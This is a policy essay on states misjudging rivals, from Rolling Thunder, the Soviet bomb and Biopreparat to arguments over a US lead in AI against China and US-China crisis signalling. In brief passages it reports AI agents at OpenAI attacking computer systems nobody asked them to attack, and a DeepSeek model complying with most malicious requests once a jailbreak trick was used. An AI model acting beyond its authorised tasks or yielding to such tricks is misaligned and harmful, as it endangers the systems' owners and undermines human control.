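4. It would order the Viet Cong to stop, and they would obey.

American planners had designed OPLAN 34A on the same principle. It escalated from harassment to attacks on important installations, then to attacks on installations critical to the economy, and finally to aerial bombing. The theory required restraint, because the United States could not threaten to destroy factories it had already destroyed. At a conference in April 1965, officials agreed that they must not "kill the hostage" by destroying the most valuable assets around Hanoi.

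By this reasoning, Hanoi should stop fighting if *D* > *p* × *V*, where *D* is the damage it expects from continuing, *V* is how much it values a united Vietnam, and *p* is how much continuing the war improves its chance of getting one. Rostow assumed that *V* was small enough that losing some industry would outweigh it. Meanwhile, *p* was rising, as South Vietnam had seven governments in 1964 and Viet Cong strength doubled. If *V* was 100 and *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the damage needed to stop Hanoi would rise from 50 to 80. So even steadily heavier bombing might never be enough to stop Hanoi if its prospects kept improving.

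For the threat to work, Hanoi also had to believe that the bombing would get worse. American officials restricted it partly because they feared that China would enter the war. These limits made the campaign cheaper and safer for the United States, but they also made it a weak signal of American resolve, since a country with little will to fight could have carried out the same attacks.

### The warnings

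Several groups tested the theory before the bombing began. The first, a small team of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of Rostow's staff, reported in March 1964 that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories and would meet American escalation with its own. The team also warned that the United States would find it hard to stop bombing without a serious loss of prestige.

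In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held a war game called SIGMA I-64. The American team bombed the North, which suffered heavily but kept up the war in the South. By the end the Americans could either expand the war, at the risk of fighting China, or back down and lose credibility. William Sullivan, a diplomat, later recalled that in the game's 1970 the United States had 500,000 troops in Vietnam and faced a stalemate there and draft riots at home. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily claimed the game was rigged.

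Senior officials played a second version in September, with a similar result. The game's imaginary president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real president did.

In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found much the same warnings throughout the SIGMA series, which ran from 1962 to 1967. But they found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, to Johnson. McNamara complained that the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage, but he could not learn from those calculations how much damage Hanoi would accept.

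American players decided how "Hanoi" would respond in the war game, so the results reflected their opinions rather than North Vietnam's actual behavior. But in November 1964, a panel of intelligence officers from several agencies reached a similar conclusion by studying the North's economy. Most North Vietnamese lived in villages that largely supported themselves, so the panel did not think the loss of industry would greatly affect their daily lives. It thought Hanoi would probably be "willing to suffer some damage to the country" in a test of wills. The panel also inferred from Hanoi's conduct that its leaders expected American resolve to weaken.

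These warnings were less independent than they appear, because Ford belonged to Johnson's team, attended SIGMA I, and represented the CIA on the working group that the November panel advised. Still, military officers were among those giving the warnings, and the forecasts were specific enough that events could have proved them wrong. The working group left the panel's doubts out of its final report and recommended gradual bombing.

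### Rolling Thunder and Hanoi's response

On 7 February 1965, the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was visiting Hanoi, and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, was in South Vietnam. Bundy telephoned Washington to say that the Viet Cong and Kosygin had "thrown down the gauntlet".

In the 1990s, Dang Vu Hiep, a Vietnamese general who had taken part in the raid as a young officer, gave a group of Americans a different account. He said that his local commander had ordered the raid and that the attackers had not known Americans were at the base. Karnow doubts that knowing this would have stopped Johnson. But Bundy's reading shows how belief in a single communist command could make a local raid look like a Soviet challenge.

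American aircraft bombed the North in reprisal and on 2 March began a sustained campaign called Rolling Thunder. According to the Pentagon Papers volume *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, the Joint Chiefs believed that bombing would work, but only if it was far heavier. Most civilian officials preferred gradual bombing, which Johnson adopted, but they had much less confidence that it would change Hanoi's course. One of their assessments gave it only "some faint hope" of improving the situation.

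Johnson also offered rewards. On 7 April he said he was ready to talk without preconditions and proposed a billion-dollar American investment in developing the Mekong river basin, in which North Vietnam could share. Its premier, Pham Van Dong, replied with his own terms for peace and dismissed the money as a "carrot" to go with the stick. In May Johnson briefly stopped the bombing to see whether Hanoi would respond. The American ambassador in Moscow tried to deliver a note explaining the pause, but his North Vietnamese counterpart refused it.

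Hanoi had little reason to bargain. It held sway over more than half of South Vietnam, and the Americans wanted it to end its support for the war before any negotiations. According to the Pentagon Papers, Hanoi saw this as close to a demand for surrender. The bombing "seemed to stiffen rather than soften Hanoi's backbone". It also made the Soviet Union less willing to help arrange a compromise.

In August 1966, a CIA study that McNamara had requested concluded that North Vietnam could keep supporting a long and growing war. That October, McNamara told Johnson that the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign had neither significantly reduced the flow of men and supplies to the South nor broken Hanoi's morale. The campaign continued for another two years.

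Historians agree that Rolling Thunder failed but disagree about why, as Kort (2017) explains in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*. Most believe that a determined farming country with foreign suppliers was a poor target for bombing. Revisionists reply that the dependence on foreign supplies was a weakness, and that the United States could have crippled the North's war effort by mining the port of Haiphong and attacking the railways from China early and hard. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* examines a related argument, that the gradual increase in bombing gave the North time to adapt.

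The revisionists have a reasonable case about capability. Guerrillas in the early 1960s needed few outside supplies, but the regular Northern troops who later fought in the South with heavy weapons needed many. Cutting off these supplies might have limited the war Hanoi could fight, but it would not necessarily have changed what Hanoi wanted, and it would have increased the risk of war with China.

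### Why leaving looked worse than going on

If the people who chose gradual bombing expected so little from it, they must have had other reasons to choose it. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, set out American aims in percentages in a draft of 24 March 1965, which Hostos Community College reproduces:

| American aim in South Vietnam | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor | 70% |
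| Keep South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands | 20% |
| Give the South Vietnamese a better life | 10% |

The first of these aims had little to do with Vietnam. The March 1964 policy memorandum, published by Vancouver Island University as *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, had already called the conflict a "test case" of America's ability to help a country resist a communist uprising. If allies were watching, even a failing war could seem worth continuing, because fighting and losing might damage their trust less than leaving early. On this reasoning, better information about Hanoi would have made little difference.

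Each new commitment also made it harder to leave. A country can quietly withdraw a few advisers, but not 200,000 troops. George Ball, the administration's leading internal critic of the war, warned in the summer of 1965 that the United States would soon be unable to stop short of its full aims without national humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those aims, "even after we have paid terrible costs", in the text reproduced by Famous Trials.

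In September 1967 Johnson received a private CIA paper on what would follow if the United States failed in Vietnam. Its author had consulted more than 30 colleagues. He expected real harm to American influence, especially in Southeast Asia, but judged that the risks were "probably more limited and controllable" than most earlier arguments had indicated. He thought the worst damage might come from divisions among Americans. Johnson kept the paper so secret that McNamara first saw it while writing his memoirs.

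### McNamara returns to Hanoi

McNamara published his memoir, *In Retrospect*, in 1995. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong", and listed 11 lessons. The first was that they had misjudged the intentions of North Vietnam, the Viet Cong, China and the Soviet Union, and exaggerated the danger to the United States. He also wrote that they had underestimated nationalism and overestimated what modern weapons could do.

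Between 1995 and 1998 he and a group of American scholars and former officials met their Vietnamese counterparts to review the decisions of the 1960s. The resulting book, *Argument Without End* (1999), blames the escalation on mutual misunderstanding and looks for "missed opportunities", moments when the two sides could have avoided or shortened the war.

The meetings produced some support for this idea. Vietnamese participants said that in 1962 Hanoi had considered accepting a neutral coalition government in the South, including Diem, for 10 or 20 years. They also said they had taken later American offers to negotiate as propaganda. McNamara pounded the table and insisted that most of the offers were not primarily propaganda (Shipler, 1997, *Robert McNamara and the Ghosts of Vietnam*).

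Members of his own delegation gave the Vietnamese some reason for their suspicion. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former under secretary of state, said that "there was always somebody around to sabotage" negotiations. Chester Cooper, who had carried many of the offers abroad, had decided by the end of 1967 that they were "a charade". A State Department study from 1969, published by the National Security Archive, found that in 1964 the United States had tried to avoid any talks that might involve South Vietnam even indirectly, so a missed opportunity for talks that year is hard to blame on a misunderstanding.

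Karnow, a historian of the war, thinks the thesis too generous to McNamara. He suspects McNamara wanted to ease his conscience by showing that both sides were responsible. Karnow also doubts that Kennedy or Johnson would have accepted the coalition of 1962, since Rusk had called such neutralism "tantamount to surrender". In *That Lousy War*, the reviewer for First Things criticizes the book as the nearly official version of a liberal view that the war was unwinnable from the start, and wants that view challenged. James Blight, one of McNamara's co-authors, defended the book in The New York Review of Books, pointing to its new Vietnamese testimony and its chronology of decisions on both sides.

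Vo Nguyen Giap, who had commanded the North's army, rejected this idea when he met McNamara. "I don't believe we misunderstood you," he said. "You were the enemy." He added that his side had missed no opportunities. Giap had reasons to say this, since admitting to a missed chance would have meant that many Vietnamese had died for something they could have negotiated. The Vietnamese hosts never supplied the archival documents they had promised, so neither his denial nor the claim about 1962 can be checked against Hanoi's records.

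Another objection is that Americans understood Hanoi well enough. Rostow declined to attend the 1997 conference because "we were awfully well informed about them". This is hard to accept from him, since he had predicted that Hanoi would give way to protect its factories. Ford's version is more convincing. He argues that intelligence officers understood the communists' goals and resilience well, but policymakers ignored them. Ford was defending his own profession, and he admits that in April 1963 the CIA's estimators toned down a gloomy report under pressure from officials. But the surviving papers from 1964 support his argument.

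### Three lessons for AI

Writers on the AI rivalry rarely argue from Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz apply the SIGMA games to a possible war over Taiwan, where recent games have also predicted a long and costly conflict. The American Spectator's *Avoiding the McNamara Trap With China* uses McNamara's record as a warning about China's growing nuclear arsenal. Neither extends the comparison to AI. The three lessons below are therefore this report's own test of what the case could support.

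Any such lesson has to allow for the large difference between the Vietnam War and the US rivalry with China. In Vietnam, the United States was fighting over territory against an opponent that *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* calls a "grossly overmatched adversary". China is a nuclear power with an economy comparable to America's, and the two countries are not fighting over territory.

**A rival may not share your goals.** Rostow valued industry and assumed that Ho Chi Minh did too. An American who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power may likewise assume that Chinese leaders must be pursuing it. Another may assume that they care mostly about economic growth and would gladly leave superintelligence alone. Both could be projecting their own priorities onto Beijing.

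The lesson is sound but less useful for AI than it would have been in 1964. Hanoi had one overriding aim, had fought for it for years and made no secret of it. That aim left little room for compromise, because only one side could govern the South. China can want many things from AI at once, and its aims may still be changing, partly in response to what the United States does. US officials in 1964 could have corrected their error by listening to their own analysts, who largely agreed about Hanoi. Analysts of China's AI policy disagree, so anyone who abandons one assumption about China's aims still has to decide which to adopt instead.

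**Chip restrictions may not change a rival's aims.** Rolling Thunder was meant to persuade Hanoi to stop and to reduce the supplies reaching the South. Americans can likewise defend the chip controls as pressure on Beijing to change course or as a limit on what it can build. Vietnam is a warning against the first defence. A shortage of computing power may leave China's aims unchanged and make it want its own chip industry more. China's chip shortage is evidence that the controls limit capability, but it does not show whether they have changed Beijing's aims.

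The comparison is weaker on how well the controls can limit capability. North Vietnam could not make its own heavy weapons, but two powerful allies supplied them. China has no ally that can replace the most advanced American chips, but it has the money and engineers to develop substitutes, which North Vietnam never had. The controls may therefore limit China's capability more at first than the bombing limited North Vietnam's, but less as time passes. If so, the revisionist complaint about gradual bombing applies to controls that Washington tightens in stages, because each stage gives Chinese companies time to stockpile and adapt. Beijing's refusal of the H200 showed some willingness to accept hardship, but going without a rival's chips is a much smaller hardship than being bombed, so the refusal is little evidence of how much more China would bear.

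**Credibility alone is not a good reason to stay in a contest.** Public promises can put a country's reputation at stake before it has decided what it is trying to achieve. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A president who adopts that language may later find it humiliating to slow down, even for a good reason. Anyone proposing a sprint could use McNaughton's table as a model and ask how much of the case would remain if no ally or voter were watching.

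For Vietnam, about 30 percent would have remained. The figure could be much higher for AI, because a China with superintelligence might be able to threaten the United States directly, which North Vietnam was too weak to do. Pulling back would also be less visible than the withdrawal of American troops from Saigon, because a government could postpone one dangerous line of AI research while its companies kept selling products and competing with Chinese ones. It would have less prestige to lose, unless it had already promised to win.

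Before the bombing began, Robert Johnson's team advised officials to set a limit on the losses they would accept and to decide what they would do if the plan failed. President Lyndon Johnson's administration did neither. A government considering an AI sprint could still do both, by stating before it starts what evidence about China, or about the safety of its own systems, would make it stop.

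## Underestimating a rival: the Soviet bomb, secret germ weapons and the case for staying ahead

The United States underestimated what its opponent in Vietnam would endure. States have also underestimated what a rival wanted and what it was building. On 20 September 1949 the CIA repeated its forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Cases like this support a different policy from the one writers usually base on the missile gap. If a rival may be stronger or more hostile than it looks, a prudent state will want a lead before it is sure it needs one.

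### Hitler's aims and Stalin's bomb

Adolf Hitler rearmed Germany after 1933, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. Many British politicians took him for a nationalist who wanted to undo the peace terms of 1919 and gather German-speakers into one state. Everything he did up to the autumn of 1938, including his claim to the Sudetenland, where about three million German-speakers lived, fitted both that view and a plan of conquest. After meeting Hitler that September, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. A leader who wanted only German-speakers had no reason to take the Czech lands, so this was the first move that clearly pointed to conquest. Later that month, Britain promised to defend Poland.

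British leaders underestimated Hitler's aims but overestimated his bombers. In 1937 official planners expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in two months, but German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Both errors favoured concession, because misjudging his aims made a deal look safe and misjudging his bombers made war look unbearable. Munich therefore counts against the view that it is always safer to assume a rival is strong.

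American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20 years, because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, and American officials learned of it only because a US weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific a few days later.

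Groves had not allowed for uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, or for spies at Los Alamos who supplied the design. The forecasting error did little immediate harm, since a single test did not give Stalin an arsenal. But the American monopoly had ended years before most officials expected, and in January 1950 an alarmed President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

### Germ weapons after the ban

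On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned its members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed, but the treaty provided for no inspections.

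Soviet leaders then expanded their own programme. Scientists had persuaded them that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and from about 1974 an organisation called Biopreparat worked on these while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its staff tried to breed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. By most accounts the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, making it the largest of its kind in history.

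*Are you really in a race?*, Belfield's essay on the German bomb and the missile gap, lists germ weapons as another mistaken race, in which the Soviet Union was the mistaken side. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat on the ban on germ weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found none. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints that the work continued.

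Fear of American cheating cannot explain the whole programme. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and its biologists had an incentive to promise the army new ones because military money paid for research they could not otherwise do.

The United States meanwhile missed most of what the Soviet Union was doing. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected scientists found the meat story plausible. Nobody in the West knew the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union, probably wrongly, of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where villagers described a "yellow rain". Biologists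 later identified the yellow spots as bee droppings.

Each government had assumed that the other reasoned as it did. Americans who saw little use for germ weapons found it hard to believe that Moscow would spend so much on them, while Soviet officials who were cheating expected the Americans to cheat too. The Strategy Bridge blames this habit, known as mirror-imaging, for the inflated American estimates of the 1950s, but this time it led Washington to underestimate the Soviets and Moscow to overestimate the Americans.

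This case is hard to reconcile with the belief that restraint reassures a rival, because the United States gave up germ weapons and the Soviet Union built more of them. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would find it too expensive or risky. One explanation is that Nixon's decision was not much of a costly signal, since a state that planned to cheat could also have destroyed its stocks and kept a small team working in a vaccine laboratory. But the case does not support racing either. An American programme would have confirmed what Moscow already believed, and the United States came to little harm without one because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Both countries needed a way to check what the other was doing. A promise to stop work on superintelligence would be similarly hard to check if the work could continue inside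 an ordinary AI company.

### Missile forecasts after the missile gap

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose RAND studies had done much to alarm Washington about a surprise attack, found that the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet offensive forces had generally been too low after the brief period of the missile gap (Wohlstetter, 1974). During those same years, the belief had spread that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet forces, and by the early 1970s many critics of American defence spending held it. To test this belief, Wohlstetter collected what two secretaries of defence had told Congress each year about the future size of Soviet offensive forces, and kept the 51 predictions that covered deployments not yet visibly under way. These predictions matter most to planners because a new American weapon takes years to build and has to face the forces that exist when it is ready.

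The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours modernising the American arsenal, complains that since the early 1960s critics have promised that American restraint would end or prevent an arms race, and that few people have checked this against the history. Even Robert Jervis did not think reassurance would have ended the Cold War. He wrote in *Psychology and Security* that greater conciliation might have brought a temporary détente, but he believed Soviet leaders would still have tried to expand their influence wherever they saw an opening.

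Some later intelligence projections were too high, so the bias towards low estimates that Wohlstetter found was not permanent. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs. The Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 a year, and according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (2008), some intelligence projections gave it as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Another ten years at 500 a year would have brought the total to only about 7,000, so those projections assumed that the pace would more than double, which it did not.

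An analyst can also overestimate a rival on one measure and underestimate it on another in the same year. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, complained that people used the phrase "arms race" without specifying whether they meant budgets, launchers, warheads or explosive power.

### The argument for an American lead

Americans who want their country to stay ahead in AI agree on the danger but disagree about how fast to go. The most ambitious proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a Manhattan-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). A House hearing in June 2025 opened in similar terms, with the claims that "we are in a new Cold War" and that whoever leads in AI may determine the future balance of power (U.S. Congress, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also wanted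 the United States to compete fiercely, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the most detailed case for staying ahead. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Chinese companies sell cheap AI around the world, and the Chinese Communist Party uses models close to the best for automated repression and cyberattacks. The paper recommends tighter controls and more exports of American AI, not a crash programme, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

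Four months later Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which quotes and criticises his passage on China, he would slow democracies only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

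The commission and Amodei therefore want opposite things from American laboratories in the short run. Both argue for a lead, based on several claims that critics have attacked individually.

Critics dispute how soon AI will decide military power. Anthropic expects armies to deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Jeff Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and supply. He also mocks Anthropic's dates, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the company's new paper looks to 2028. Bauschard adds that before AI-driven drones can fly, people still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers.

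Ding's objection to the dates has weakened since he wrote in May, because models now do part of the work of building better models. His objection about adoption still holds for drones and logistics but is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a model can do much of the work itself. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole access to that model could have looked for the same bugs to exploit them, though Ding notes that the episode also showed that many of the browser maker's systems were already fairly well protected.

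**A Chinese lead would be dangerous.** Anthropic cites the use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and argues that AI could end a dictatorship's dependence on human enforcers. It also thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

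Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. But Amodei considers both outcomes. He expects the Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI, and to be able to dominate democracies militarily if they keep control. Ding's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern, but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace. Brookings also judges that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Anthropic's argument can hold even if Brookings is right, because a country that follows closely could acquire dangerous models without trying to win.

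**The United States can build a long lead and keep it.** In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra, an Anthropic official, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could be about 18 months without distillation. Anthropic's paper also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Ding warns that export controls on chips could speed up China's own chip industry, which would matter more if AI takes a decade to affect national power. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began and has still not caught up.

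The Soviet bomb supports the company's concern about theft, since spies helped Stalin catch up, but it offers less support for the rest of the plan. American officials also believed they were many years ahead, because they thought they controlled a scarce material. They proposed an agreement, the Baruch Plan, from that position of strength, but the Soviet Union rejected it and kept working on its own bomb.

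Anthropic argues that a lead makes AI safer, because companies and governments will skip precautions in a close race and China will be readier to discuss safety with a country well ahead of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports the first point, but only if the leader chooses to use its lead to improve safety. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He signed a weaker version in June. Ferguson, a historian, thinks the United States and China should negotiate arms control for AI instead.

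A long lead could also frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. In the first official reaction to Amodei's essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese analyst objected that Amodei wanted to contain China and have its cooperation at the same time. Later that month, however, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents while the export controls remained in force. So containment does not rule out all cooperation, though it may limit it.

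Many people who argue for keeping a lead also profit from it. Transformer recalls that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Ferguson describes a political fund with more than $125 million, backed by an OpenAI founder, which argues that AI rules would help China win. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain if governments kept Chinese models out. Commercial interest does not explain everything it proposes, since Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside the company and legal limits on how fast it can go.

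### Which error is commoner

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, thought that statesmen more often imagine a hostile plan than overlook a real one. Parts of every government regard suspicion as their job, and officials feel that assuming the worst is the safe choice. He offered this as a hypothesis and did not count cases.

Counting the cases in this history would not settle the question:

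| Who misjudged whom | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1937 | Bombing power | Overestimate |
| Britain on Germany, 1938 | Hitler's aims | Underestimate |
| United States on Germany, 1942–44 | Atomic programme | Overestimate |
| United States on Soviet Union, 1949 | Progress towards a bomb | Underestimate |
| United States on Soviet Union, 1957–61 | Long-range missiles | Overestimate |
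| United States on Soviet Union, 1960s | Future offensive forces | Underestimate |
| United States on Soviet Union, 1970s | Future ICBM warheads | Overestimate |
| United States on Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | Germ weapons | Underestimate |
| Soviet Union on United States, 1970s and 1980s | Germ weapons | Overestimate |

The table has five overestimates and four underestimates, but people remember these cases because they were dramatic or because they suit an argument. Belfield's essay covers the late forecast of the Soviet bomb in a single clause and the missile gap in several pages. The table leaves out correct estimates, which few people write books about. The essay mentions British intelligence on the battleship race before 1914 as a possible example.

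Underestimates are also more likely to become famous than overestimates. An underestimate often ends in an attack or an unexpected test, which everyone notices. After an overestimate, usually nothing happens, and nobody can tell whether the extra weapons deterred the rival or the rival never meant to attack. Suppose that governments make 120 overestimates and 60 underestimates, and that half of the underestimates become famous but only a tenth of the overestimates do. History books will then contain 30 underestimates and 12 overestimates. A reader would conclude that governments usually underestimate their rivals, when in this invented example they overestimate them twice as often.

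Wohlstetter's method avoids much of this problem because he included every prediction of a certain kind, whether or not it proved right. But the 51 predictions he collected cover only one rival over a short period, and they concern its capabilities, not its intentions. Nobody has a comparable list of judgements about rivals' intentions.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments form those judgements in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She drew on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders often overlooked the costly signals that many theorists had expected governments to look for. Leaders relied instead on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, and interpreted these impressions through what they already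 believed. Intelligence services inferred a rival's intentions mainly from its military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to measure.

Chamberlain's impression of Hitler misled him. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped to convince him, correctly, that Soviet aims were changing, while his intelligence agencies, still counting Soviet weapons, were slower to see it. So both personal impressions and weapons counts can make a rival seem more or less hostile than it is. An intelligence service that infers aims from weapons will tend to exaggerate the hostility of a frightened state that has armed heavily, and to miss the ambitions of a hostile state that has barely begun to arm. Yarhi-Milo examined only three cases, all of them democracies judging dictatorships, and did not set out to measure which error is more common. Her findings do suggest that analysts of AI competition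 may be tempted to infer what Chinese leaders want from chip counts and test scores, because those are much easier to find out.

### What each error costs

Even if governments are usually too suspicious, they may be right to stay that way. Jervis pointed out in 1968 that leaders have to consider the harm from each mistake as well as its probability, and that they may see an unnecessary arms race as a smaller risk than trusting an enemy.

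The trade-off is easy to calculate if the only choice is whether to race. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is racing, *N* the harm from racing needlessly and *M* the harm from holding back while the rival races. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *N* for a state that races and *p* × *M* for one that holds back, so racing is better when *p* is greater than *N*/(*N* + *M*).

If a needless race does 20 units of harm and a missed one does 80, the threshold is 20/100, or 20 percent. Someone who thinks hurried AI development is dangerous in itself might put the harm of a needless race at 60, which raises the threshold to 60/140, or about 43 percent. Two people could therefore agree on a 30 percent chance of a Chinese sprint and still disagree about whether to start an American one.

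The formula assumes that the right decision costs nothing, so that a race against a real competitor is free. That is plainly false if racing itself could end in a loss of control. It also assumes that racing always prevents the harm of being beaten. The thresholds change a good deal without these assumptions:

| Assumption | Needless race costs 20 | Needless race costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The right decision costs nothing | 20% | 43% |
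| Racing costs the same whether or not the rival races | 25% | 75% |
| The same, and racing prevents only half the harm | 50% | Racing never pays |

A further assumption is that the rival's choice does not depend on one's own. Suppose racing brings a loss of 20 if the rival stays out and 40 if it joins, and there is a 35 percent chance that it races. The expected loss is then 27 from racing and 28 from holding back, so racing is slightly better. If an American sprint would raise the chance of a Chinese one to 70 percent, the expected loss from racing becomes 34, and holding back is better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but in this example the risk of provoking the rival makes holding back the better choice even though the original fear was reasonable.

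Governments also have options besides racing and holding back. Protecting American models from theft might have a downside of 1 point whether or not China is racing, and prevent 10 of the 80 points of harm if it is. That would be worth doing if the probability that China is racing were above 10 percent. Someone who thinks this unlikely can therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI and still want tighter security at the laboratories.

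## Crises, warnings and hotlines: from Korea and Cuba to the US-China AI channel

Governments would have less need to guess at each other's aims if they could state their intentions and be believed. In October 1950 China warned the United States that it would fight if American troops entered North Korea. Officials in Washington received the warning within hours but discounted it, and within a month Chinese and American soldiers were fighting. In 1965 China sent another warning, this time over Vietnam, and the two countries avoided a second war.

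### Two Chinese warnings

By the end of September 1950, UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, the old border, and were preparing to cross it. China had no diplomatic relations with the United States. Soon after midnight on 3 October, Premier Zhou Enlai summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. He said that a crossing by South Koreans alone would not matter.

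Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, did not trust the messenger, whom many American officials considered too friendly to the communists. President Truman suspected that Zhou was trying to influence a coming UN vote on Korea. Acheson also thought China had no reason to feel threatened by the UN forces, which is the mistake at the centre of Jervis's spiral model. American troops crossed into North Korea within the week. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention, and that at most 60,000 Chinese troops could cross the Yalu river. The first Chinese units crossed it four days later, at night. By late November about 300,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea, and they drove the UN forces out of the North.

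In the spring of 1965, with American bombs falling on North Vietnam, Zhou tried again. He gave a message to President Ayub Khan of Pakistan, who was due in Washington in April, but Johnson postponed the visit. On 31 May the foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave it to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, and London passed it on. It had four points:

1. China would not start a war with the United States.
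2. China meant what it said.
3. China was prepared.
4. If the United States bombed China, that would mean war, and the war would have no boundaries.

In *Informing the Enemy* (2005), the historians Hershberg and Chen treat this exchange as signalling between enemies. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement, through public signals and quite possibly private messages. Johnson never invaded the North, and he kept most of the bombing away from a strip along the Chinese border. American analysts already assumed that the communists were trying to limit the war when they completed the CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (1965), nine days after Chen Yi's message.

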